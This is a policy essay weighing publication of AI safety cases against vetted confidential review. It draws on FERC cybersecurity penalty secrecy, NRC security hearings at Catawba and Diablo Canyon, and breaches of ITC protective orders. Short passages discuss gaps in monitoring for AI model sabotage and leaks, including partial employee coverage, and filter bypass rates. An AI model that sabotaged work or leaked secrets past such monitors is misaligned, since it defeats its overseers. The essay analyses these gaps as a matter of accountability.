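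METR has not claimed that its arrangements solve these problems. It said it stood by the Frontier Risk Report's conclusions despite the compromises, and called the exercise "an excellent step forward" towards a model that others could repeat. It also said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and asked for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the October agreement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would let a second group check METR's results, but only if the developer gave that group access too.

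## The case for publication and against closed review

Under protective orders and confidential reviews, the public learns what a few approved people concluded but cannot check their reasoning against the evidence. METR acknowledged this problem with its November assessment of Anthropic, which left readers heavily dependent on METR's judgement. Supporters of publication think developers should release as much of a safety case as they safely can. They also worry that private access for a few critics gives developers an excuse to release less.

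### What critics give up by signing

Suppose a critic reads a restricted safety case and finds that the developer tested its monitoring system only against attacks it had built the system to catch. Under FERC's model protective order, the critic could explain the flaw in sealed testimony but not, without permission, in an article. Sealed testimony may be enough when a judge can act on it, but no judge decides whether a US developer may release a model. Pressure to fix the flaw would have to come from customers, legislators, journalists and other researchers, and the critic could not tell them what was wrong.

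Signing a confidentiality agreement can also make critics cautious about their own independent findings. If a critic read about a flaw in a restricted filing and later found a similar one by testing the public model, the developer might suspect a leak, and the critic would have trouble proving otherwise. Some experts would probably refuse access to stay free to speak.

A restricted document also has far fewer readers. Few people ask FERC for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII), and many of those who do are not critics. The requesters listed in the Federal Register (2016) include utilities, gas pipelines, consultants and federal agencies as well as academics and public interest groups. Nobody can predict whose knowledge will matter. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini made one of their best points by citing a trading firm's faulty software, an example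 that a panel chosen for its AI expertise might never have thought of.

Finally, an access procedure can make excessive secrecy look reasonable. An agency can answer complaints by saying that anyone with a serious need may apply, but if few people do, nobody tests whether the secrecy was justified. Something close to this happened at FERC.

### The utilities that broke cybersecurity rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) enforces reliability standards for the electric grid, including cybersecurity standards. When it penalises a company, it files a notice of penalty with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The penalty takes effect on the 31st day after filing unless the company requests a review or FERC starts one.

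FERC's rules require a notice of penalty to name the company, and the matter normally becomes public once NERC files the notice. The rules make an exception for cybersecurity incidents and for cases in which publicity would endanger the grid. FERC meant the exception for limited situations, but according to FERC and NERC's *Joint Staff White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (2019), NERC asked for secrecy in every cybersecurity notice but one from July 2010 onwards. FERC's staff did not assess any of these requests until 2018, when someone first requested a company's name under the Freedom of Information Act.

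FERC already had a procedure for sharing CEII with people who signed a non-disclosure agreement, but it would have been of little use here. Customers wanted to know whether their local utility had broken the rules mainly so that they could tell their neighbours, which the agreement would have prohibited.

In January 2019 Michael Mabee, who had processed information requests for the federal government for two decades, asked FERC for 1,384 names. He described the dispute in a sworn court filing, *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee* (2025). Utility groups, writing jointly as the Trade Associations (2019), objected to the release and noted that his requests covered 242 dockets. Other people tried to intervene in the penalty cases to ask for the names. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association and two other trade groups argued that this was the wrong procedure and that FERC should hold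 a public rulemaking if it wanted to change its practice.

In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed a compromise. At the time, the public version of a notice usually described the violation and the repair but left out the company's name. Under the proposal, a public cover letter would name the company, the standard it violated and the penalty, and a confidential attachment would hold the details. NERC would file the notice only after the company had fixed the problem.

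The staffs argued that this would make the grid both safer and more open. Readers could sometimes work out a hidden name from the published details, and an attacker with both would know whom to attack and how. The staffs conceded that naming companies might lead hackers to scan those companies' systems or send them phishing emails, but thought the cover letter would not help anyone plan a focused attack.

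The Joint Trade Associations (2019), a coalition that included utility groups and a council of large electricity customers, opposed the plan. Utility Dive quoted industry comments from October 2019 that transparency "also can benefit malicious actors". Three lawyers, Hutchins, Tiao and Eames, argued that Congress had firmly favoured security in the FAST Act, and questioned whether FERC should still weigh security against openness. Consumer advocates, state representatives and members of the public wanted more disclosure, according to S&P Global (2020).

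In September 2020 the staffs sided with the industry and went further than restoring the old system. They announced that NERC would ask FERC to treat each filing as CEII in its entirety and would stop posting even redacted versions, so people who had asked for the names lost access to the details too.

Some of Mabee's best evidence came from the old public versions. He compared two notices that NERC filed on the same day in July 2010, about two companies that had broken the same standard on background checks and training for people with access to critical systems. NERC reported that both had fixed the problem. FERC gave him one company's name in September 2019 but refused to give him the other's in January 2021. Mabee could point out the inconsistency because anyone could read what each company had done. Nobody could publish a similar comparison of notices that NERC has filed under the 2020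 policy.

Mabee sued FERC in 2019. By January 2025, FERC had released 141 names of companies with violations and refused to release 1,349, so he had received just over 9%. FERC (2024) argued in its motion for summary judgment that the FAST Act exempts the names from disclosure. Mabee replied that the companies had fixed all the violations more than five years earlier, and most more than ten. He said several utilities had asked to recover the penalties from their customers, who did not know about them. FERC had even withheld the names of some companies that broke a standard on managing vegetation around power lines, apparently because NERC had filed those violations together with cybersecurity ones.

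Mabee also noted that NERC publishes a list of all 1,744 registered companies and their functions, which he thought would be more useful to terrorists. This argument is less convincing, because the list does not show which companies have had poor security. But a lapse in staff training that a company corrected a decade ago reveals little about its defences today. FERC's argument would be far stronger for a recent violation, but FERC has applied much the same secrecy to old and recent violations.

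The court had not ruled when Mabee filed his declaration, more than five years after the suit began, and no later ruling appears to be public.

### The NRC's easier test for commercial secrets

The NRC has also made it easier for companies to have commercial information withheld. Until November 2025, 10 CFR 2.390 required them to explain how disclosure would cause substantial harm to their competitive position. The NRC removed this requirement because the Freedom of Information Act contains no such test and the Supreme Court had rejected it in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), according to *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* in the Federal Register. The NRC found no disadvantage in the change, and companies may still provide the explanation if they wish.

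The NRC's legal reasoning is sound, but it overlooked that the change makes withholding harder to challenge. Commercial information is now confidential if the business customarily keeps it private, or at least closely held, according to *Protected Materials in Public Rulemaking Dockets* (2020) from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. A company can say that about almost anything it has never published. The old explanation of competitive harm gave opponents a specific claim to dispute, such as that a rival could copy a process from a particular page. Under the newer test, an AI developer could withhold the number of prompts it used to test a filter just because it had never released such figures.

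In August 2026 the NRC issued a follow-up to bring the rest of section 2.390 into line. It called the changes administrative and said they kept its long-standing balance between protecting commercial information and being open about its decisions. Because it considered them uncontroversial, it used a direct final rule, which takes effect after 75 days unless the agency receives a significant adverse comment within the first 30. A single comment raising an issue serious enough to need a substantive response would force the NRC to withdraw the rule and answer the objection before trying again. It is unclear whether anyone sent such a comment, but if nobody did, the rule took effect between mid-October and mid-November.

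### What readers can find in published AI reports

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage also let ordinary readers examine the company's defences. The company rated them against nine routes to disaster, including a model leaking Anthropic's own secrets. It called its monitoring for such leaks weak and its evidence that the model was not inclined to leak anything only moderate, so readers could see that this was one of the routes it was least able to rule out. They could also see that the most systematic monitoring covered the use of Anthropic's coding tool by about 90% of employees, and conclude that occasional sabotage might escape notice.

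Readers could also question the reasoning without seeing a confidential appendix. Part of Anthropic's argument was that its new models differed little from earlier ones, which had caused no catastrophe. That is reasonable for a small improvement, but it becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

Publication is better at exposing weak arguments than false premises, because readers without access are much less able to discover that a factual statement is wrong. Anthropic corrected its account of how training affected the model's written reasoning only after METR questioned it privately, and a member of the public could not have made Anthropic check.

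### Evidence that is too dangerous to publish

The main objection to publication is that attackers could use some evidence, such as prompts that defeat a filter, the day it comes out, while a repair might take weeks. The same prompts might also work on other companies' models. Publishing too much is also harder to correct than withholding too much, because a developer cannot take back what it has published.

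The dispute over the penalty notices supports openness mainly because the companies had already fixed their violations, but a safety case also describes weaknesses that still exist. FERC warned when it wrote its penalty rules that merely identifying a company with a vulnerable system could help attackers focus on it, as FERC and NERC noted in 2019. Harmless facts can also become dangerous in combination. A developer could safely say that its monitoring covers 90% of employees, but probably not if another document showed which teams made up the other 10%.

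Delaying publication can solve part of this problem. NERC would have waited for a repair before naming the company, and an AI developer could publish the details of a failed safeguard after replacing it. The developer would first have to check that the attack no longer worked on other models in use.

### Publishing the argument and explaining the gaps

ACUS recommends that an agency screening public comments on proposed rules redact only the personal or confidential commercial information that needs protection and publish the rest. If it cannot redact a comment effectively, it should consider summarising the data or, where many similar comments are affected, combining their information with help from data scientists to ensure that nobody can separate it again. It should withhold a whole comment only if these methods would still reveal protected information, and should then describe the missing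 material in as much detail as it safely can.

ACUS excluded national security information from this advice. It also did not address what an agency should do when it relies on protected material to justify its own rule. A developer whose safety case depends on secret evidence is in a similar position. But developers could still follow the advice by trying the least restrictive method first and describing whatever they leave out.

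FERC already combines findings from its non-public cybersecurity audits into public reports. In October 2025, its staff published general lessons from that year's audits. According to *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*, a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, most of the companies' procedures met the requirements, but some potential violations and security risks remained. FERC published another report on its 2026 audits. These reports can help other utilities avoid the same mistakes, but customers cannot use them to find out whether their own utility made any. A report that combined results from several AI developers would have the same limitation.

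For a single safety case, redaction and summary would usually be more informative. A developer might write:

> *This example is invented.* "Our filter blocked 99.2% of 2,000 test requests for help with making a toxin. The other 16 all used the same disguise. We consider this acceptable because a second filter stopped 15 of them. In Redaction 1, we withheld about 60 words describing the disguise, for public safety, because it still works on the first filter. Our conclusion depends on the second filter's result, given above. We will reconsider this redaction when we replace the first filter."

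Readers could now ask, without knowing the disguise, whether 16 requests were enough to test the second filter and whether an attacker could keep trying until a request got through. A vetted critic would need restricted access only to the 60 words and the test records behind them, and could discuss the rest of the argument freely.

Parts of this approach already exist. Anthropic has promised to try to justify its redactions, and California requires large developers to publish safety documents and to describe and justify any redactions in them. But developers write these explanations themselves and can get them wrong, as METR found when it compared Anthropic's reasons with the hidden text. Someone independent would still have to make that comparison, but one or two readers could do it and publish their verdict without revealing the text.

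## Whether challengers with restricted access have changed decisions

Letting critics read restricted evidence is worthwhile only if it changes something. A challenger might win, leading the agency to refuse a licence or attach conditions to it. A challenger who loses might still improve the record by forcing a correction or getting a weakness written down where the agency has to deal with it. An applicant who expects a hostile reader might also fix problems before filing. Two disputes over nuclear security, at the Catawba plant in South Carolina and at Diablo Canyon in California, produced long written decisions that show a good deal about how challengers win or improve the record, but much less about what applicants do before filing.

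### Plutonium fuel at Catawba

In February 2003 Duke Energy asked the NRC for permission to test four assemblies of mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which contains uranium and plutonium, at its Catawba nuclear plant. The test was part of a US–Russian programme to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium by using it in power reactors. Because the plutonium in fresh MOX fuel can be used in weapons, Catawba would have to follow stricter security rules from the day the fuel arrived until it went into the reactor. The NRC had written these rules for plants that handle large amounts of such material, and Duke asked for exemptions from those on worker clearances, access and searches, physical barriers, and tactical response teams.

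The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League (BREDL) asked for a hearing in August 2003. Neither Duke nor the NRC's staff disputed its standing. Its lawyer, Diane Curran, and its expert, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, held security clearances above the level needed for Safeguards Information (SGI). Duke asked the Licensing Board for a protective order, which the board issued on 15 December. Curran and Lyman then read the security plan that Duke had filed for the new fuel.

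BREDL submitted its security contentions the following March, and in April the board reworded and admitted one of them, which alleged that Duke had not shown that the exemptions were lawful, in the public interest and free of undue risk. Duke had described the security measures it would add, and those it considered unnecessary, in the unpublished part of its application, so BREDL could hardly have challenged them in detail without access. Catawba therefore supports part of the case for vetted critics, because restricted material led to an objection that the judges agreed to hear.

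### What the Commission would not let BREDL see

BREDL also wanted to know what standard the plan had to meet. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC had sent reactor owners new security orders with confidential attachments. One contained a revised "design basis threat", the agency's description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. BREDL said that without these orders it could only make a "sheer guess" at the standard. On 29 January 2004 the board told the staff to hand over the orders and related guidance, though not the classified documents BREDL had also requested. A few days later the board gave Curran and Lyman the right to attend a closed meeting between the staff and Duke, and the staff cancelled the meeting in response.

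The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2004) of 18 February reversed both rulings. The Commission held that a need to know requires information to be "indispensable", not just relevant, which at this stage meant indispensable to writing a contention. It reasoned that the case concerned only the extra security that MOX fuel required. It said everyone could assume that Catawba would obey the general orders, and neither Duke nor the staff intended to measure the MOX plan against them. On the meeting, the Commission reasoned that a board runs the hearing but has no authority over the staff's own review.

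BREDL had held back its security contentions until the Commission settled this dispute, according to a later Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) order. The argument then resumed in discovery, when parties obtain evidence from each other. Lyman told the board that he needed details of the plant's armed response force because an attacker's plan would depend on how the guards would probably respond. Duke's lawyers and the staff's lawyers disagreed on how strictly to read "indispensable" at this stage, as another NRC order shows.

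The board also granted BREDL access to two classified documents containing security guidance for the country's two existing plants of the stricter type. In October 2004 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reversed that ruling too and clarified the test for discovery, according to its *Commission Orders for 2004*.

| What BREDL sought | Licensing Board | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's security plan for the MOX fuel | Granted under a protective order, December 2003 | Left in place |
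| NRC security orders issued after September 2001, with guidance | Granted, January 2004 | Reversed, February 2004 |
| Attendance at a closed meeting between Duke and the staff | Granted, February 2004 | Reversed, February 2004 |
| Two classified guidance documents | Granted in discovery, 2004 | Reversed, October 2004 |

In explaining the October ruling, the Commission said there was "no rational reason" for security at Catawba to differ significantly from what was already there. BREDL protested that this decided the whole case before the hearing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2004) of 8 December denied this, saying that the Commission had left the adequacy of Duke's measures to the board. But it acknowledged that disputes over access sometimes require the Commission to consider matters that arguably touch on the merits. A challenger who asks for a document may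 therefore get an early and unwelcome opinion on the case.

BREDL entered the hearing knowing Duke's plan but not the size, training or weapons of the attacking force that the NRC expected such plants to stop. "In effect, the commission has tied one hand behind our backs," Curran said in SecurityInfoWatch's *Fight over Duke Energy Fuel Test Pits Security, Disclosure*.

### The closed hearing and its four conditions

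The board heard the security contention in a closed hearing from 11 to 14 January 2005, which produced more than 1,500 pages of transcript. Duke presented five witnesses, the staff six, and BREDL only one, Lyman. BREDL supplied scenarios showing how attackers might steal the fuel, mainly because Duke asked for them. Duke and the staff testified that these attacks would probably fail. BREDL replied that it had never meant the scenarios as definitive tests and that they still exposed weaknesses.

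The board ruled on 10 March and released a public version in April, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Partial Initial Decision* (2005), with rows of Xs covering the sensitive passages. It granted all the exemptions, but on four conditions. Duke had to:

- change a security procedure so that it applied to everyone, including security officers
- show, in tabletop exercises and mock attacks held before the fuel arrived, that it could counter an attempted theft
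- continuously monitor one part of the site until the fuel was in the reactor
- finish, write down and carry out its procedures for receiving and guarding the fuel, including coordination with local police

Even with the redactions, much of this can be traced to the closed hearing. The change of procedure followed a concession Duke made there about its armed officers. BREDL had stressed that Duke had never held certain kinds of exercise, and the board said it was troubled by the same gap. The board added that the NRC had apparently not observed a mock attack at Catawba since 1997. It explicitly credited BREDL with pointing out a problem in the guards' coverage, which led to the monitoring condition. The last condition arose because Duke was still completing some of its procedures at the time of the hearing.

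BREDL also won an argument about what the rules meant. The NRC required a plant like this to defend against a small group able to operate as "two or more teams". Duke and the NRC staff thought preparing for two teams was enough. The board agreed with BREDL that Duke had to be ready for more than two, since otherwise a licensee could prepare only for whichever attack was easier to defend against.

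BREDL lost on other points for lack of evidence. It gave few specifics about the guards' training or physical fitness, and the board accepted Duke's account of both. The board had already ruled for Duke on the group's one remaining safety contention after a separate hearing in July 2004.

The NRC's staff had reviewed the same plan and issued the licence amendment and exemptions on 3 March, a week before the board ruled. They later argued that none of the four conditions was necessary. The hearing therefore brought out problems that the staff had either missed or considered unimportant. The judges may deserve some of the credit, but they would have held no security hearing if BREDL had not read the plan and objected to it.

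### How the Commission removed the conditions

No party appealed, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took up the case on its own initiative and disapproved all four conditions on 20 June (*Memorandum and Order*, 2005). It thought the board had given too little weight to the evidence from Duke and the staff and had exaggerated how attractive the fuel would be to terrorists. It also said the board should have referred the question about teams to the Commission instead of interpreting the rule itself.

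The Commission's main example was that Duke's guards could defeat either of BREDL's two attack scenarios. This is a little unfair to BREDL, which devised the scenarios without seeing the NRC's description of the attackers. Lyman might have devised a more troubling one if he had known what attacking force to assume. The scenarios are redacted, so outsiders cannot judge how good they were.

BREDL lost legally. Duke kept its amendment and its exemptions, and the conditions lasted just over three months. But Duke had already complied with them by the time the Commission ruled. The Commission acknowledged that the question might be moot but said it was ruling anyway so that nobody would think it approved of the conditions.

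So a challenger with restricted access changed what happened at a nuclear plant. It is less clear whether the change made anyone safer, because the Commission believed the existing arrangements were already good enough. Similarly, if a critic of an AI safety case persuaded a regulator to make a developer repeat a weak test, the developer and the regulator would have the new result even if a higher official later decided that the old test had been adequate.

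### Diablo Canyon: a victory on public law and a closed door

Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to build a storage site for spent nuclear fuel at Diablo Canyon, and a group called San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace opposed it. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused on principle to include the effects of a terrorist attack in its study, partly because it thought a public process was the wrong place to discuss sensitive security issues.

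The group challenged that refusal and won in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that security concerns might justify changing some NEPA procedures but did not excuse the NRC from doing the analysis.

The group didn't need restricted documents to win, because the NRC had refused openly and the dispute was about the law. Its victory did not bind courts elsewhere. In March 2009 the Third Circuit decided that the NRC did not have to consider a terrorist airstrike before renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, according to Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009).

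After the 2006 ruling, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told its staff to revise the environmental assessment to cover the likelihood and consequences of an attack (*Memorandum and Order*, 2008). The staff published the final version in August 2007. They estimated that even in the most severe plausible attacks, the nearest resident would probably receive a radiation dose well below 5 rem, and concluded that storing the fuel would have no significant effect on the environment. The group had obtained the missing analysis, but the analysis supported the decision the NRC had already made.

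The group feared an attack that would set fire to the fuel and its metal casing and contaminate a wide area. It doubted that the staff's figures included such a fire, because the published doses looked too small, but it could not check because the staff had kept their attack scenarios secret. It asked to see the underlying studies in a closed hearing. Its lawyer in the appeal was Diane Curran, whom the NRC had earlier allowed to see Duke's security plan. The Commission refused, saying that the risks of sharing the information outweighed any benefit "even under protective order".

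The group went back to the Ninth Circuit and lost. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Thomas (2011) rejected the group's claim to a closed hearing under each of the two laws it had relied on.

NEPA does not require hearings, and it leaves public disclosure to the Freedom of Information Act. In a 1981 case about a Navy site in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons, the Supreme Court held that an agency may have to weigh environmental effects in its decision while keeping the resulting documents secret. Mothers for Peace argued that the parties to a case should be able to see more than the general public. Thomas found no such distinction in the 1981 ruling and declined to add one.

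The Atomic Energy Act entitles people to a hearing if a licensing decision may affect them. But Congress did not specify what the hearing must contain, and courts have generally left that to the NRC. Thomas therefore treated a closed hearing as a matter for the NRC's discretion, and found its reasons for refusing one adequate. He accepted that the group's lawyer and expert might have suitable clearances, and that the NRC might already have procedures for a closed hearing, but neither gave the group a right to one.

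The ruling means that a vetted critic cannot assume that clearances and a promise of confidentiality create a right to see the evidence, but its scope is limited. Mothers for Peace had not disputed that the documents were exempt from the Freedom of Information Act or accused the NRC of breaking its own regulations. Thomas did not decide what a challenger could demand under a regulation that did provide for access, and the judgment does not prevent an agency from granting access voluntarily.

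Thomas also said that the NRC still had to consider whatever information the group submitted. This safeguard was weak in practice. The staff assured the Commission that they knew about the fire scenarios and that the scenarios did not change their conclusion. The court accepted this assurance, although the group never had a chance to test it.

Mothers for Peace did improve the record in smaller ways. The Commission ordered the staff to list their sources and give the legal exemption for each document they withheld, and it had a presiding officer check the result. It also agreed to hear a complaint that the staff had ignored contaminated land and non-fatal illnesses such as cancers that develop later, but rejected it because the group had offered little evidence. In court the group said it did not want to reopen those questions unless the NRC also considered more attack scenarios, its main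 concern from the start.

In both disputes, the Commission guarded its own information about threats more closely than the applicant's plans. BREDL could read Duke's plans for protecting the fuel but not the NRC's assessment of what attackers could do, and Mothers for Peace could not learn which attacks the NRC staff had considered. Critics of an AI safety case might face the same difficulty if they could inspect a developer's safeguards but not a government's assessment of potential attackers.

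### Counting requests and results

Estimating how often access works requires knowing how many people asked for restricted material, how many received it, how many used it in a filing, and how many of those filings changed a decision. FERC's 2016 order gave only the number of people who asked. That number can be a very poor guide to the others, as researchers found when they applied for data under the EU's Digital Services Act.

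The Catawba case produced many rulings on access but no lasting licence conditions. The board listed 20 of its own orders as examples of its work on discovery and sensitive information, and it cited six Commission orders that followed appeals. The case led to one admitted security contention and four licence conditions, and none of the conditions survived.

Both would leave out what Duke did in the meantime. A fair count would include temporary conditions, corrected documents and changes an applicant made voluntarily after reading a contention. It would also separate results that depended on restricted material from those that did not. The 2006 Diablo Canyon ruling, for example, would count as a success for challengers but not as evidence for protective orders.

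### Care taken before anyone objects

Applicants may prepare better filings because a qualified opponent could read them. If so, much of the benefit of a right of access might come in cases that nobody contests. A company that expected an expert like Lyman to study its security plan might first question its own engineers more closely. An AI developer might repeat a doubtful test before a critic could ask about it.

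This effect is hard to observe because an observer would have to know what the applicant would have written if no outsider could have seen the filing. Companies rarely publish early drafts, and a problem they fix before filing leads to no contention or ruling.

Applicants also face other pressures to take care over security. While BREDL was pursuing its case, Duke answered questions from the NRC's staff in January and April 2004. In October it completed security improvements that the NRC had required after the 2001 attacks. It was also writing new procedures for handling the MOX fuel. Duke may have taken more care over these because Lyman was going to read them, or it may have done the same work anyway to satisfy the staff.

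The number of objections does not establish whether restricted access has changed decisions either. Challengers might file fewer objections because applications have improved or because they expect to lose. Access could even make filings worse if lawyers, worried about hostile readers, advised engineers to write less down.

A regulator could measure whether applicants make fewer errors when they expect outsiders to read their filings. It could introduce access for some types of application before others, then compare how many errors its staff found in each group's first filings. AI developers could keep a dated copy of each safety case from before they learned that outsiders would read it, for comparison with the version they submit. METR's reviews of successive versions of Anthropic's reports show corrections that followed a reviewer's comments, but not any mistakes that Anthropic avoided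 because it expected METR's review.

### Why the litigated cases are a biased sample

A dispute produces a long written decision only if neither side gives way. The challengers need a lawyer and usually an expert who will stay with the case, and the applicant must prefer a fight to a compromise. If a utility's opponents find a mistake in its restricted data and persuade the company to correct it in a settlement, no judge has to rule on the mistake. Anyone searching the decisions for evidence that access works will probably miss that case, even though it is one of the better examples.

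Failures are also missing from the published cases. The staff may refuse a request, and the requester may decide that an appeal isn't worth the effort. Another requester may get the documents but not understand them, or may find nothing wrong and drop the matter, which is reassuring but produces no ruling. Because both successes and failures are missing, we cannot tell whether the published cases make access look better or worse than it is.

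We also can't learn much about other subjects from Catawba and Diablo Canyon, because the two cases are too alike. In both, Curran represented opponents of the same agency in a dispute about terrorism in the decade after the 2001 attacks. BREDL also had unusual advantages, since nobody disputed its standing and its lawyer and expert both had clearances. The Commission called the Catawba amendment "sui generis", or one of a kind.

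Participants' own accounts are an uncertain substitute for the missing cases. *Anti-Plutonium Campaign Wins Concessions*, published by the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League in April 2005, credited the group's intervention for the four conditions. This was largely fair, but the publication also claimed that a former energy secretary's speech had helped persuade the judges to reject Duke's argument that the fuel was an unattractive target. The judges had written that they gave the speech little weight. Two months later, the Commission disapproved all four conditions.

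## Whether people given restricted access keep the secrets

When the NRC refused to show Mothers for Peace its attack studies, it said the risks outweighed the benefits even under a protective order. An AI developer's head of security could make a stronger case for refusing. If a critic leaks a list of prompts that defeat a safeguard, nobody can recall the copies. A signed promise lets the developer sue afterwards, but it doesn't stop a recipient who has decided to leak or a hacker who breaks into the recipient's laptop. Spies who can't get into a developer's network may find a university office or a small charity much easier to break into.

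The risk also grows with the number of readers. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of leaking or losing a document, independently of the others. With ten readers, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%, and with 50 it is nearly 40%. Nobody knows the actual chance per reader for AI critics. If hundreds of the developer's employees can already open a document, giving three critics access would add little risk, provided the critics guard it as well as the employees do.

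The best evidence on whether outsiders keep secrets probably comes from trade disputes, in which lawyers routinely read confidential data belonging to their clients' rivals.

### How trade lawyers get their rivals' data

The US International Trade Commission (ITC) decides whether subsidised or unfairly cheap imports have injured an American industry. It also hears "section 337" cases, mostly about imports alleged to infringe patents and other intellectual property. In an import-injury case, it sends producers, importers and purchasers questionnaires about their output, finances and prices. The ITC's *Notice of Request for Extension of a Previously Approved Information Collection* (2026) explains that the agency then releases the completed questionnaires to the parties' representatives under an administrative protective order. A foreign steelmaker's lawyers can therefore read an American competitor's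 figures but may not show them to their client.

According to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Summary of Commission Practice Relating to Administrative Protective Orders* (2024), recipients of data in import-injury cases promise to use it only for the investigation and any later review, to lock it away when they are not using it, and to keep it off shared computer systems unless access is limited to authorised people. They must promptly report any possible breach. The Commission's *Safeguards APO Applications*, a form for cases about surges in imports, also requires some applicants to describe their job and disclose their financial holdings in the company they represent. These disclosures are a check for conflicts of interest, which would also worry AI developers.

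The penalties look severe. The ITC can bar someone who breaks a protective order in an import-injury case, along with their partners and employer, from practising before it for up to seven years. It can also refer the matter to federal prosecutors or a professional ethics panel.

### Twenty-five breaches in five years

The ITC publishes summaries of its completed breach investigations. The summaries for fiscal years 2020 to 2024 describe 25 cases, and the ITC found a breach in every one.

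| Fiscal year | Import-injury cases | Section 337 cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2023 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 16 | 25 |

The jump in 2022 probably doesn't mean that lawyers became more careless. The U.S. International Trade Commission counts a breach in the year it finishes investigating, and its *Summary of Commission Practice Relating to Administrative Protective Orders* (2021) noted that the commission had just begun to offer a faster, one-step procedure for these investigations.

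The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Revisions to Administrative Protective Order Forms and Applications* estimates an average of about 344 applications for access a year in import-injury cases. If that average held for all five years, the nine breaches came from about 1,720 applications, or roughly one breach for every 190. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the estimate covers a three-year period that is earlier than those five years or overlaps them, and because a single breach can involve many people.

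Section 337 cases have no matching figure. The nearest is the whole caseload of the U.S. International Trade Commission, whose *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) counted 166 completed investigations that year, including economic studies. An average of five breaches a year is small by comparison. But the summaries leave out breaches that judges handle while a section 337 case is still before them, so the true number is higher, even without counting breaches that nobody noticed.

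### Careless mistakes and deliberate misuse

The U.S. International Trade Commission (ITC) treated 24 of the 25 breaches as entirely unintentional. In most of them, someone filed a document publicly without removing all the confidential information. The ITC's summary for 2022 describes a paralegal who changed the confidential text in a brief to white and converted the file to a PDF, which left the text recoverable by anyone. In another case that year, 18 lawyers at one firm could have caught confidential information in a footnote, but none did until after the firm had filed the document. In a 2024 case, an economic consultant showed a slide containing confidential pricing data at two meetings, and then on a large screen at a public hearing.

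The exception appears in the U.S. International Trade Commission (ITC)'s summary for 2023. Lawyers at one firm used data from a finished ITC case to draft a filing in a related lawsuit before their opponents had agreed. They also gave the data to a colleague who had not signed the protective order. When the opponents refused permission, the firm tried to remove a confidential exhibit but filed it publicly by mistake. The ITC found that the public filing was inadvertent, but that using and sharing the data was not. Even in this case, nobody seems to have meant to publish or sell a rival's secrets.

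The way these breaches came to light makes that record less encouraging. In 14 of the 25 cases, someone outside the responsible firm noticed the mistake first. It was opposing counsel or another party in 12 of them and the ITC's staff in two. Opposing counsel are good at catching these mistakes because they know their own client's secrets and read what the other side files. They would be much less likely to find out that a lawyer had quietly told a client what a rival charges. The trade record is therefore good evidence about careless publication but not about private tips.

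One firm left 79 confidential exhibits on the ITC's public filing system for about 15 months because its team omitted the "-C" that marks an exhibit as confidential. The firm then spent more than 1,000 hours trying to repair the damage. After another mistaken filing, two lawyers asked everyone who had received the brief to destroy it, and two recipients never replied.

### What happened to those responsible

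In 23 of the 25 cases, the heaviest sanction the ITC imposed was a private letter of reprimand. The other two ended in warning letters, which the ITC doesn't count as sanctions but considers if the same person breaches an order again. It did not publicly reprimand or suspend anyone.

The U.S. International Trade Commission (ITC) has occasionally gone further and disciplined lawyers publicly. Bloomberg Law's *Quinn Emanuel Whacked for Spilling Apple’s Secrets* (2016) reported that the ITC publicly reprimanded a large law firm that had represented Samsung against Apple. The ITC cited "pervasive problems at the firm" in protecting Apple's information but imposed no fine. The ITC's *Administrative protective orders; breaches, sanctions, etc* describes an older case in which it named two lawyers who had breached an order after each had already been privately reprimanded for an earlier breach.

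Treating honest mistakes mildly is sensible, because people are less likely to report themselves if they expect severe punishment. But the ITC uses its harshest penalties so rarely that we can't judge from its record how well those penalties deter deliberate leaks.

People who challenge secrecy can also face enforcement. The law firm Sterne Kessler describes an economic expert who had signed a protective order and later filed freedom-of-information requests for parts of sealed hearing transcripts. He thought the passages did not deserve protection and reflected badly on his business. The ITC began a sanctions proceeding against him because his requests cited particular confidential passages, but a federal district court halted it. A critic who thought an AI developer had redacted too much would need a safe way to identify the passage, such as a sealed request to whoever rules on redactions.

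### The missing record at the NRC and FERC

Neither the NRC nor FERC appears to publish a similar account of breaches by intervenors, so we can't tell whether intervenors keep secrets better or worse than trade lawyers do. The Catawba case doesn't settle the question, because its disputes were about what else BREDL's representatives could see, and judges have little reason to record that people kept information secret as promised.

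A lack of reported breaches is stronger evidence of compliance in some settings than in others. Someone could misfile a document on the NRC's electronic docket, as lawyers do at the ITC, but the applicant's lawyers read an intervenor's filings closely and would probably notice. If intervenors often made such mistakes, some of the resulting disputes should have appeared in published rulings.

FERC's position is different because many people who receive Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) never take part in a case, so no opposing lawyer reads what they write afterwards. FERC relies on discretionary audits and on recipients to report their own breaches, so a leak could easily go unnoticed. In 2016, trade associations complained of a leak that allegedly came from a former commissioner, not a challenger.

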